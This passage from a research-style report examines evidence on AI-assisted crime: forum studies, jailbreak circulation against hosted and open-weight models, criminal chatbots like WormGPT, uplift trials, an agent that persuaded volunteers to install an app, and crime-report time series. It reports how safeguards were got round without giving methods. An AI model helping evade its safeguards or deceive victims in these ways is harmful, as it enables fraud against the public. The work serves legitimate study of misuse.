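Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that AI gave beginners the skills they lacked. Most people who reported success with AI coding could already program, and they used chatbots instead of searching for error messages or consulting cheat sheets. In 2024, one user tried ten scripts for downloading email, couldn't get any of them to work, and then got a working one from ChatGPT on the first attempt. But most such stories were about day jobs and hobbies. Several forum members warned that someone who can't read code won't know which part is broken or how to ask for a fix.

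Forum users tended to ridicule attempts to make malware with AI. In early 2025 a user posted instructions for using DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to hide a malicious program from antivirus software. Another replied that if future malware were made this way, a threat analyst could finish the day's work in an hour. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model.

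Beginners gained little partly because ready-made scripts already circulate on the forums, often for free once they have become less useful. A novice who can copy one doesn't need a new one written. Hughes and colleagues also found that beginners valued belonging to a hacker community as much as the knowledge they picked up there, and disliked the idea of learning from a chatbot instead. This fits social learning theory better than the idea that a model turns an isolated novice into a hacker.

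The threads that Dupont and colleagues read contain more disagreement. In April 2025 an experienced member of Dread wrote that AI had lowered the barrier a little for scripts and phishing emails, but that good malware still took advanced knowledge. A French-speaking user who called AI a great time saver worried about what a beginner might do with it. Another person claimed to have used DeepSeek to write several remote-access tools and programs for stealing cryptocurrency. If true, that claim would count against the Cambridge finding, but the poster offered no evidence and did not indicate how much they already knew.

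Dupont and colleagues rated the technical level of each conversation. They rated 39.9% as low, where nobody showed knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use; 28.2% as medium, with participants who could judge a model's shortcomings and suggest remedies; and 31.9% as high, with people who seemed able to build and run AI systems themselves. These figures don't show what share of the offenders interested in AI are novices, because a thread may mix beginners and experts, and because the ratings measure knowledge of AI, which a veteran fraudster may lack. But nearly a third of the conversations involved technically capable people, so the hesitation that the study describes was not confined to amateurs.

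Concerns about AI made up 17.6% of the themes that the researchers coded. Half of these concerns were doubts about whether the technology worked. Members complained that models invented functions that did not exist and lost track of complex tasks. Some resented the flood of AI-written posts on their own forums. Others assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic would cooperate with the police, and suspected that criminal alternatives might be police traps or contain back doors that let sellers steal from buyers. A few rejected AI outright, and one seller advertised his software as written by a human.

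Dupont and colleagues concluded that in the first half of 2025 criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity, and that only a small group of innovators had expertise in it.

### Spam, bots and romance fraud

Hughes and colleagues found much more practical use of AI in low-level money-making schemes. Many forum members build websites, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from the advertising. Their income began to fall in 2024, which they blamed on people asking chatbots instead of searching and on the AI summaries that Google places above its results. They responded by using language models to fill more websites with text. Others used the models to generate e-books or to run social media accounts whose posts looked less mechanical than those of older bots. These schemes often earned a few hundred dollars a week, and people still spent a lot of time editing and disguising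 the output.

Romance fraud changed in a similar way. Some fraudsters used AI to talk to more victims at once, while others used it to deceive a few more convincingly or to get fake accounts past identity checks. In early 2025, one seller of sexual content described answering customers in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, appearing on video calls with an artificial face. But forum members reported that a complicated question could expose an automated chat. They thought victims were becoming warier and that some lonely people now preferred an openly artificial companion. In a 2023 discussion of artificial "influencers", one member guessed that 4,995 of 5,000 imitators would fail.

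These trades relied on automation long before ChatGPT. Each message or web page earns very little, so a tool that makes them cheaper to produce is useful even if the quality is mediocre. The model mainly helped people already in the business produce more, which harms the public but doesn't lower the skill barrier.

Evidence from outside the forums suggests that larger fraud operations were also moving cautiously. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports interviews about romance-baiting scams, in which criminals cultivate a relationship before stealing the victim's money. In the interviews on AI, which ran from late 2024 into 2025, interviewees described using models to vary the opening "wrong number" message, collections of shared prompts, and small tests of many chats run in parallel. None reported AI agents handling the whole relationship-building stage or the entire scam. The researchers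 expect full automation eventually, because the work is already scripted and divided into separate jobs.

### Safeguards as friction

In the threads that Dupont and colleagues coded, jailbreaking accounted for 12.8% of the themes and using commercial models effectively for only 8.8%. Members argued about which models were easiest to jailbreak. They considered DeepSeek permissive and Anthropic's Claude resistant, although these were opinions, not test results. The table lists the tools they mentioned most.

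| Mainstream model | Mentions in 61 threads | Criminal tool | Mentions in 50 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32 | WormGPT | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | FraudGPT | 9 |
| Claude | 12 | DarkGPT | 8 |
| Grok | 11 | ChaosGPT | 3 |
| Llama | 6 | GhostGPT | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | SpamGPT | 3 |

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and by 2 February somebody on the criminal forum XSS had posted a supposed way around its restrictions. The trial lag for that model was at most 13 days.

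However, jailbreaks for hosted models did not last. Hughes and colleagues describe early successes followed by widespread frustration from late 2024, when working methods became hard to find and usually failed within a week. Members then began sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models that they ran on their own computers. Developers cannot update these copies, so the jailbreaks keep working, but the models are slower and weaker than hosted ones. One XSS user told advocates of locally run models that they would never get 1% of the speed and power of a commercial model.

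Hughes and colleagues argue that this friction matters even though determined people get through. A fraudster who needs one answer can keep trying until a jailbreak works. Somebody who wants to run a business on the model needs a method that works every day for thousands of requests, and one that fails every week is too unreliable. They also noticed a group selling fake nude images of women for about $1 each in 2023. People would hardly pay for images that any free tool produced on request, so the researchers suggest tracking such prices to measure how well safeguards work. They contrast this trade with the Grok episode of early 2026, when an ordinary product made such images easy for anyone to make.

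This evidence is reasonable but indirect. Nobody has compared two similar forums, one using a model with safeguards and the other using a model without them. Frustration could also have grown because members were attempting harder things. And safeguards offer no protection when a request looks innocent, such as when a drug dealer asks for a program to sort customer records.

### Claude from January 2026

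Innocent-looking requests of that kind became common in 2026. From January, Hughes and colleagues saw mass adoption of Claude for "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting the model write it. They read 575 threads from this period closely and found that members overwhelmingly used Claude for the general software that illegal businesses need, as legal ones do, and seldom for malicious code.

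Criminal forums took up the updated Claude models in the same months as legitimate software companies, so they did not obviously trail behind. One would expect such a short lag for a finished product. If a developer had withheld such a model from everyone for three months, the forums would probably have adopted it about three months later.

Fast uptake did not turn beginners into successful criminals. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools without expertise. Others had accumulated programs they did not understand and could not maintain. A typical poster announced a finished project and then complained that nobody would buy it, since everyone else could now make something similar. Scammers sold fake Claude upgrades to other members. Some members discussed agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own, but mostly for dull administrative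 work and running bots.

Hughes and colleagues think the larger effect on crime may come through employment. Forum members had grown more anxious about losing programming work since mid-2025, and by 2026 many reported falling prices and a shortage of freelance jobs. Skilled programmers who can't find legal work might turn to fraud. If so, keeping a model away from criminals wouldn't prevent this, because the cause would be legitimate employers using the model.

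### How AI talk spread through Dread

Sundriyal and colleagues assigned nine Dread communities to six stages of fraud, from technical tools to money laundering. To track AI across these stages, they searched the communities for 32 expressions such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT".

| Stage | Communities | Posts and comments | AI mentions before ChatGPT | AI mentions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
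| Capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 14 | 668 |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards, card skimmers | 102,059 | 6 | 90 |
| Technique | Fraud, refund scams | 171,290 | 58 | 228 |
| Identity | Fake IDs, forgeries | 16,645 | 5 | 25 |
| Execution | Targeting banks | 6,467 | 0 | 3 |
| Extraction | Laundering | 11,231 | 0 | 5 |

AI mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards, a reported 20.3-fold increase. The researchers divided the later mentions by 35 months, but the period from December 2022 to the end of data collection in January 2026 is 38 months. Dividing by 38 gives 26.8 mentions a month and an 18.7-fold increase, which is only slightly lower.

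The choice of search terms matters more, because many of the 32 terms are names of products that did not exist before ChatGPT, and "ChatGPT" itself accounted for 375 of the matches. Some of the increase was therefore bound to happen even if members' behaviour changed little. The researchers also compared monthly totals without adjusting for how busy Dread was. AI remained a minor subject. The 1,102 items that mentioned it made up 0.30% of the collection, and 62% of them came from the hacking community.

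At the end of the chain, AI first came up in the community focused on targeting banks in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and in the laundering community in February 2025, after 27 months. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning the hacking community could give of what will happen further down the chain.

Three and five mentions are too few to support that. Suppose that three mentions fall at random within 38 months. The first would arrive after 9.5 months on average, but the chance of waiting at least 18 months is

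(20/38)³ ≈ 0.15,

or about one in seven. The delay in the banking community could easily be luck. For five random mentions the chance of waiting 27 months is (11/38)⁵, or about 0.2%, which looks much more impressive. That calculation assumes, however, that the five mentions were independent of one another. All five were comments, and none opened a thread, so they may have come from a single conversation. In that case there was really only one event to date, and the chance of its falling so late is 11/38, or 29%.

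The evidence that these two communities rarely discussed AI is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they started discussing it late. If their members had mentioned AI as often as those in the technique communities did, the banking community would have had about 11 mentions and the laundering community about 19. But even if they did start discussing AI late, that would not show when they started using it, because a launderer can have ChatGPT draft a letter to a bank without posting about it on Dread.

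Sundriyal and colleagues also examined which accounts link the stages. They found that 71.6% of accounts posted at only one stage. The 8.8% that were active at three or more stages, which the researchers call bridgers, wrote 48.4% of all the content. Their median time on the site was 206 days, compared with less than a day for everyone else. Some of this follows from the definition, because someone who posts often is more likely to appear at several stages.

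The researchers also compared the overlap in membership with chance, which gives firmer evidence of how ideas might travel. They randomly reshuffled users among communities, keeping the number each person had joined the same. The first three stages shared two to three times as many members as the reshuffled data would predict, while the last three shared less than a third of the predicted number with one another. Many people could therefore carry a technique from hackers to card thieves and fraudsters, but few could carry one from forgers to launderers.

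About half of the bridgers posted at one of the last three stages as well as at earlier ones, so they were well placed to bring a new tool to the later stages. A core of 89 accounts was active at all of the last three stages and at least one earlier stage, and produced 6.8% of the content. It is plausible that bridgers brought AI to the later stages, but this is a guess because the study does not trace who wrote the AI mentions.

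### The market for criminal chatbots

In 2023, sellers began to offer chatbots made for crime. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) counted 212 malicious chatbots, but only 14 were services for sale, found by searching 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums. The other 198 were public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate websites where anyone can give an existing model new instructions. A project counted as malicious if it gave at least one usable answer in three attempts at a harmful request.

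The 212 chatbots ran on eight models. Of the 198 public projects, 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and all but two used hosted models from OpenAI or Anthropic. So most of these supposedly criminal chatbots were ordinary commercial models with someone else's jailbreak added. Developers that kept the weights on their own servers still had their models used in this market, but they retained some control. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the services on sale stopped working.

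Lin and colleagues began their search on the day of ChatGPT's release. They found the first public project in February 2023 and the first service for sale on 12 April 2023, about four and a half months after the release. Listings for such services rose from two to 12 between July and August. Monthly subscriptions cost up to $199, while a conventional worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, sold for $399.

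The products were poor. Depending on which of the nine services the researchers could test, between 5% and 67% of replies to requests for malicious code contained a program that would compile, the step that turns code into something a computer can run. BadGPT cost $120 a month but did worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. The researchers also asked for exploits for two known flaws in a call-centre program. They received 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked. The phishing emails read smoothly, but 83 American volunteers identified 78% of them as phishing, compared with 69% of older emails written by people. The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, so these tests don't show what a criminal could obtain now.

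WormGPT became the most famous of these services after the email-security company SlashNext publicised it in July 2023. Its seller advertised it as a criminal alternative to ChatGPT. According to The Record's *By criminals, for criminals*, SlashNext's researchers had it write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice, and found the result remarkably persuasive. This was an experiment, with no victim. *WormGPT* (Kelley, 2023), the post that announced the discovery, ends by offering readers a demonstration of SlashNext's product.

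WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI released in June 2021. IBM dates the first promotion of malicious chatbots like this on dark-web forums to early July 2023, about 25 months after GPT-J's release but only seven months after ChatGPT's. Anyone could have built WormGPT in 2021, but ChatGPT seems to have created the demand by showing millions of people, including criminals, what a chatbot could do. SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023) dates WormGPT to 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, apparently confusing it with GPT-J.

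The delay before criminals used these tools in real operations is harder to estimate. IBM reported that offenders were already using WormGPT for email fraud, but there is little public evidence of how well it worked. Lin and colleagues paid for access and never received it, and other buyers reported the same. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* quotes a reviewer who called it "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT". Krebs on Security's *Meet the Brains Behind the Malware-Friendly AI Chat Service 'WormGPT'* (2023) identified its creator as a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who by 8 August was adding restrictions. He told Krebs on Security that roughly 200 customers had paid. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments worth $28,325 over about eight weeks, after which WormGPT closed, with press attention given as the reason.

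Hughes and colleagues quote a farewell message, apparently from the developers of a widely reported criminal chatbot that also ran on GPT-J. In it, the developers conceded that their chatbot was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT itself.

Discussion of criminal chatbots has declined since early 2024. Offenders have largely replaced them with jailbroken mainstream models, open-weight models run at home, and resold accounts for commercial models. By 2026, many forum members used Claude for work that needed no jailbreak. Some of the old brands survived. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in the 2025 threads they studied, but 21 of them came up only once or twice, and experienced members dismissed several as marketing stunts or scams.

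### Whether capable offenders keep quiet

Like OpenAI's monitoring after GPT-2, these studies cover only people who discuss misuse online. Dupont and colleagues acknowledge that skilled offenders may withhold their most valuable knowledge and that some posters may be undercover analysts. The forums might therefore show mostly disappointed amateurs, while professionals profit from AI without posting about it.

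Hughes and colleagues reply that real gains would create a visible secondary market, as earlier cybercrime tools did. By mid-2026 they had found no such market for AI that ran denial-of-service attacks, managed networks of infected computers or moved stolen money. Their method seems able to detect gains, because spammers and romance fraudsters posted many guides and boasts on the forums despite having as much reason for secrecy as anyone.

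The more exclusive forums look a little different. In May 2025 a seller on Exploit.in advertised an AI system that would phone victims in several languages and talk to them like a person. Others offered to develop custom AI tools, and in March the forum opened an AI section after members complained that they were falling behind. Advertisements don't prove that the products work, but this is the kind of market Hughes and colleagues say to expect, and it appeared on a forum that vets its members. As on the open forums, most of the promising ideas involved fraud and few involved malware.

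A market for criminal AI tools may also fail to appear because legitimate products are good enough. When people on the Cambridge forums asked for AI-driven bots, others told them to use legitimate companies' products. An offender who gets what he needs from an ordinary subscription has nothing to buy from other criminals, except perhaps a stolen account. As mainstream models improve, the absence of special criminal tools therefore becomes weaker evidence that criminals aren't using AI.

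A decline in discussion is just as ambiguous. Hughes and colleagues take the decline in talk about criminal chatbots as a sign that the chatbots were not much use. Talk about generating articles with AI also declined after an early peak, but they suggest that members stopped discussing this method because it worked. Both readings are plausible because the researchers read the threads and saw complaints in one case and success in the other, a difference that a count of posts alone would not have shown.

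The secondary-market argument is therefore strongest for methods that many ordinary offenders would want to buy. If AI had made hacking easy for beginners by July 2026, thousands of them would have been asking for help, showing off and selling to one another, and the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. The argument is much weaker for a ransomware gang with its own programmers or a group working for a state. Such groups don't need customers, so ten of them could use a model every day without any visible change on public forums.

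## Trials of whether models help unskilled people

Someone who succeeds at a task with a chatbot might have succeeded without it, so researchers run uplift trials to measure how much a model helps. They recruit people with little experience of a task and randomly assign them to work either with an AI model or with only ordinary resources, usually the internet. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may already be more motivated or skilled than those who don't.

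### Reading the result of a trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI models help novices do biology laboratory work. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. In one task, growing human cells in culture, 53 of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of the 76 who had only the internet (55.3%).

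Luck could account for some of that, since one group may happen to contain more dexterous people. The standard error estimates how much the difference would vary if the researchers repeated the trial many times:

√(0.688 × 0.312 / 77 + 0.553 × 0.447 / 76) ≈ 0.078

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 15 points, on either side of the result, from roughly −2 to +29 points. The models may have had no effect, or may have raised the success rate by half. The result is statistically insignificant because the interval includes zero, but that is not evidence that the true effect is zero. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many participants.

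### Biology novices

Hong and colleagues ran their trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The main test was to complete three tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the group without models (6.6%) completed all three.

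With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The model group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore looks more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these people and these models.

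Models of the same generation helped novices far more with problems solved at a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on difficult problems. With access to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models, the novices were 4.16 times more accurate than with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The design was looser than that of the laboratory trial, since ten participants simply alternated between working with and without models.

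The most likely reason the two results differ is that a model can supply a complete written answer, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice what has gone wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Some participants also used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the model group, for example, never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

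These findings quickly became dated. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to one of its senior researchers in reflections published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models.

The closest published test of a newer model used biologists with PhDs instead of novices. In early 2026 Anthropic asked them to write a plan for recreating a known virus, and graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make it fail. The 12 biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and the ten who used its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. None of them produced a complete plan. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, and it applied safeguards suited to a model that could. By June the company was treating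 its newest models as able to give such help, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

### Hacking

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with chatbots such as o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The differences in completion rates could generally have been due to chance.

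The novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the chatbot gave people enough basic knowledge or encouragement to keep going. Safeguards probably lowered the results. Half of the people with AI were refused answers, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts to get one. The trial therefore measured what novices could do with models that had safeguards, whereas Hong and colleagues tested them with the filters off.

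The results were already out of date when RAND published them in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck.

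No novices took part in the retest, so it measured what the agent could do rather than how much it helped unskilled people. But when an agent can do the whole task from a plain request, the user needs little skill beyond installing the software. A more serious limitation is that nobody was defending the simulated systems. Real defenders may notice an intruder and respond, and they can use AI too.

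Models have improved further since then. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the AI Security Institute's estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking task a leading model could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Newer models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have outpaced that trend. Even at the estimated rate, the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026 would multiply the length by

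2^(16/4.7) ≈ 11.

### Phishing and scams

Trials of deception usually measure how victims respond, not how well novices use a model. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent phishing messages to 101 people. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent them to about 7,700 university staff as part of their security training. The table gives the share who clicked the link.

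| Message | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control or generic | 12% | 4.1% by people, 3.7% by AI |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | Not tested |

AI matched the human experts in the smaller experiment but did much worse than people in the larger one. Chance may explain part of the disagreement. If the 101 people in the smaller experiment were split evenly, each group had about 25, and the 95% interval around the apparent tie would extend about 28 points in each direction. Czybik and colleagues also used only small open-weight models that ran on a single graphics card, and they expect commercial models to do better.

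The advantage of AI personalisation over generic messages was smaller in some groups than overall. Among staff with little information about them online, 12.7% clicked on a personalised AI message and 7.6% on a generic AI one. Among those with the most public information, the figures were 6.3% and 5.6%. Still, the personalised emails cost about three cents each, while writing 100 by hand took nearly 12 hours. An attacker who could not write a convincing email could afford to send many mediocre ones. However, someone would first have to build the system, and skilled researchers did that in both experiments.

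*Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested a longer deception. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The agent and the human partners recommended different apps, and the human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. The experiment is decent evidence that AI can replace a barely trained worker, but weak evidence that it outperforms a professional.

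*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) found that text models gave relatively little help with complex fraud, such as impersonating a chief executive or stealing an identity. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this testing involved more than 20,000 runs on 14 models, with requests framed as coming from non-technical people, skilled individuals or organised groups. The study had no human participants. The researchers scored the models' replies, so they could not observe how a novice would have used them.

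### Why trials and forums differ

On criminal forums, AI mainly helped people who already had skills. The trial results are consistent with this for difficult practical work, where novices mostly failed with or without a chatbot, but not for written work. RAND's novices, if anything, gained more than its technical participants did.

Results from a hacking contest fit the forum evidence better. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the results of 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams did much better with AI, while less skilled ones did worse. But the organisers did not assign AI to teams at random, so the teams that used it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

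Motivation explains some of the disagreement between the trials and the evidence from forums. Participants in the laboratory trial received hourly pay and attended 37 of 39 sessions on average. A beginner on a forum can copy somebody else's script, give up or keep to lawful projects. So trials estimate what novices could do if they persisted, rather than what they choose to do on forums. Even with this persistence, most participants in the laboratory trial failed.

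The choice of task seems to matter more. Models helped most when their output was the finished product, such as an answer, an email or a friendly chat, and less when the user had to act on it and recognise mistakes. That matches the forums, where spammers and romance fraudsters gained more from AI than would-be malware writers did. On this reading, there is little conflict between the trials and the forum evidence.

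It also suggests that agents could help unskilled people more, because they test and repair their own work. Old models explain much of the failure in RAND's trial, but not all of the failure on the forums, where newcomers still struggled with up-to-date Claude models in 2026. Sperisen and colleagues tested capabilities dating from only about three months before the forum records end in July, so beginners may not yet have learned to use them.

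Finally, a trial leaves out most of what makes crime difficult. Nobody in RAND's study had to find a victim, launder money or avoid arrest. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which draws on interviews with insiders, describes a scam operation of about 300 people. A model could plausibly take over the work of 87% of the staff, but senior specialists always handled the stage at which victims paid large sums. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI said that their operations used ChatGPT daily. They said cost was the main barrier to full automation, since the labour of trafficked people was still cheaper. A model can therefore be very good at part of a crime without turning outsiders into successful criminals.

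### The rare offender who seeks mass harm

All this evidence concerns offences that many people attempt, and it is a poor guide to what someone who wants to kill thousands could do. Fraud does harm through many small successes, so the typical offender's results matter, but one successful attack with a biological weapon could kill that many people even if every other attempt failed.

Suppose that 20 people seriously attempt such an attack in a decade, each with a chance p of succeeding. The probability that at least one succeeds is

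1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

If p is one in 1,000, this comes to about 2%. If a model raises p to one in 100, it comes to about 18%. A trial with 77 people in each group could not reliably detect that difference, because the expected number of successes would be about 0.08 without the model and 0.8 with it. The numbers are invented, but they show how a trial can find no significant uplift even when the model raises the risk ninefold.

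Failures of this kind also tend to stay hidden. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo without causing any known illness. The authorities learned of this only after the cult's nerve-gas attack on the city's subway in 1995. Someone who tries with an AI model's help and gives up may leave no trace, so nobody can tell from the absence of attacks how many people have tried or how close they came.

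The average lag is also of little use here, because most of these offenders will never succeed and the important date is when the first one does. If 20 people worked independently, each with a constant chance of success over time and an average wait of ten years, the first success would come after six months on average. Evidence that ordinary criminals take years to adopt a technology is therefore of little help in estimating when the first success will come.

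None of this proves that the risk is high. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future study found fivefold uplift, presumably because skill is just one of the obstacles. Common crime also provides evidence about some of the things a rare offender would need. For example, it can show how fast jailbreaks circulate.

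Novices may be the wrong people to study. To explain why it had launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Scientists in these programmes already have laboratories and training, and a model might save them time in ways that a novice trial could not detect. In its post, METR calls for trials with teams of experts but warns that they will be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

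## Whether recorded crime rose after a model's release

Crime reports count victims, though incompletely, whereas trials measure what people can do with a model and forum posts show what they say about it. If many offenders start using a new model soon after its release, crime reports should rise soon afterwards. Researchers can look for such a rise with interrupted time-series analysis, a method often used in public health to evaluate policies that they can't test in a randomised trial.

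### Fitting and projecting a trend

The analyst fits a straight line to the counts from before an event and extends it past the event, as an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. A second line, fitted to the later counts, may start higher or lower than the projection (a jump) and may rise more or less steeply (a change of slope). One regression equation estimates both:

Y_t = β₀ + β₁T_t + β₂D_t + β₃A_t + ε_t

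- Y_t is the number of reports in week t.
- T_t is the number of weeks since the data began. β₀ is the level at the start and β₁ the weekly trend before the event.
- D_t is 0 before the event and 1 after it, so β₂ is the jump.
- A_t is the number of weeks since the event, and 0 before it. β₃ is the change of slope.
- ε_t is the random variation that the lines leave unexplained.

Suppose a fraud hotline receives 100 reports in week 0, and the weekly count rises by two each week. A developer releases a model in week 10, when the old trend would give 120 reports. The line fitted to the later counts starts at 150 and rises by five a week, so β₂, the jump at release, is 30 and β₃, the change in slope, is 3. By week 14 the fitted count is 100 + 2 × 14 + 30 + 3 × 4 = 170, which is 42 more than the 128 expected from the old trend.

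β₂ would be large if offenders adopted the model almost immediately. If they adopted it gradually over a year, β₂ would be close to zero and β₃ would be positive.

### The jump after ChatGPT

*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) applied the method to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The data came from two websites that collect reports of abuse. Server administrators use AbuseIPDB to report internet addresses that were the source of attacks or spam. The site shows only the latest 30 days, so Luu and Samuel assembled 464,190,074 reported addresses from archived copies, covering January 2022 to October 2023. They also took 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams from Chainabuse, dated January 2021 to October 2023.

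Ordinary regression treats weekly counts as independent, but a high count tends to follow another high count. Luu and Samuel therefore repeated both analyses with an ARIMA model, which lets each week's count depend on the previous one. For Chainabuse, they also adjusted for the price of Bitcoin. The table gives their weekly estimates with 95% intervals.

| Estimate | AbuseIPDB (addresses) | Chainabuse (scam reports) |
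|---|---|---|
| Trend before release | +14,110 (−454 to 28,700) | +4.2 (1.3 to 7.2) |
| Jump | +1,120,000 (625,000 to 1,610,000) | +722 (416 to 1,028) |
| Change of slope | −16,670 (−35,300 to 1,961) | +10.2 (0.3 to 20.1) |
| Jump, ARIMA | +1,120,000 (518,000 to 1,720,000) | +700 (58 to 1,342) |
| Change of slope, ARIMA | −16,670 (−56,600 to 23,200) | +13.6 (−10.2 to 37.4) |

If the old trends had continued, there would have been about 4.6 million addresses and 950 scam reports a week at the end of November 2022. The jumps are increases of roughly 24% and 76% over those levels. Both also pass the ARIMA check, though the Chainabuse increase does so only narrowly.

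The changes in slope are much less certain. Luu and Samuel report sustained growth in cryptocurrency scams after the release, but in the ARIMA version the interval includes zero. On AbuseIPDB, they estimate that the jump of 1.12 million addresses was followed by a decline of 16,670 a week. At that rate, 800,000 of the jump would be gone after 48 weeks, about where the data end, and all of it after 67. They call the decline trivial because they compare a single week's fall with the whole jump. The interval for the decline is wide enough that there may have been none at all.

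The Chainabuse regression also seems to have left out about 117,000 of the 281,115 reports. The fitted values in a regression of this kind must add up to the same total as the data, but the fitted weekly numbers add up to only about 164,000. This discrepancy is unexplained.

### Other explanations for the jump

Luu and Samuel acknowledge that their method cannot account for every other influence and that readers should be cautious about inferring cause and effect. The collapse of FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, could also explain their cryptocurrency result. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's release, leaving customers unable to withdraw their money. This gave fraudsters a large new group of targets for recovery scams, which promise to retrieve lost funds for a fee. It probably also made cryptocurrency owners more suspicious and more likely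 to report suspected fraud. Adjusting for the price of Bitcoin does not account for either effect.

The regression could barely separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of FTX's collapse. Suppose that FTX's collapse raised reports by 100 a week, starting three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and that ChatGPT had no effect. With 100 weeks of earlier data, as in the Chainabuse series, the regression would still estimate a jump of 88 reports a week on ChatGPT's release date.

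The collapse of FTX cannot easily explain the rise on AbuseIPDB, which has little to do with cryptocurrency, but the season might. The pre-release data run from January to November 2022, and the post-release data begin in December, so any change that happens every winter would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

Changes in reporting could affect both series. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so the count depends partly on how many systems are connected and how readily they file reports. A few large new contributors could raise the count even if attacks did not increase.

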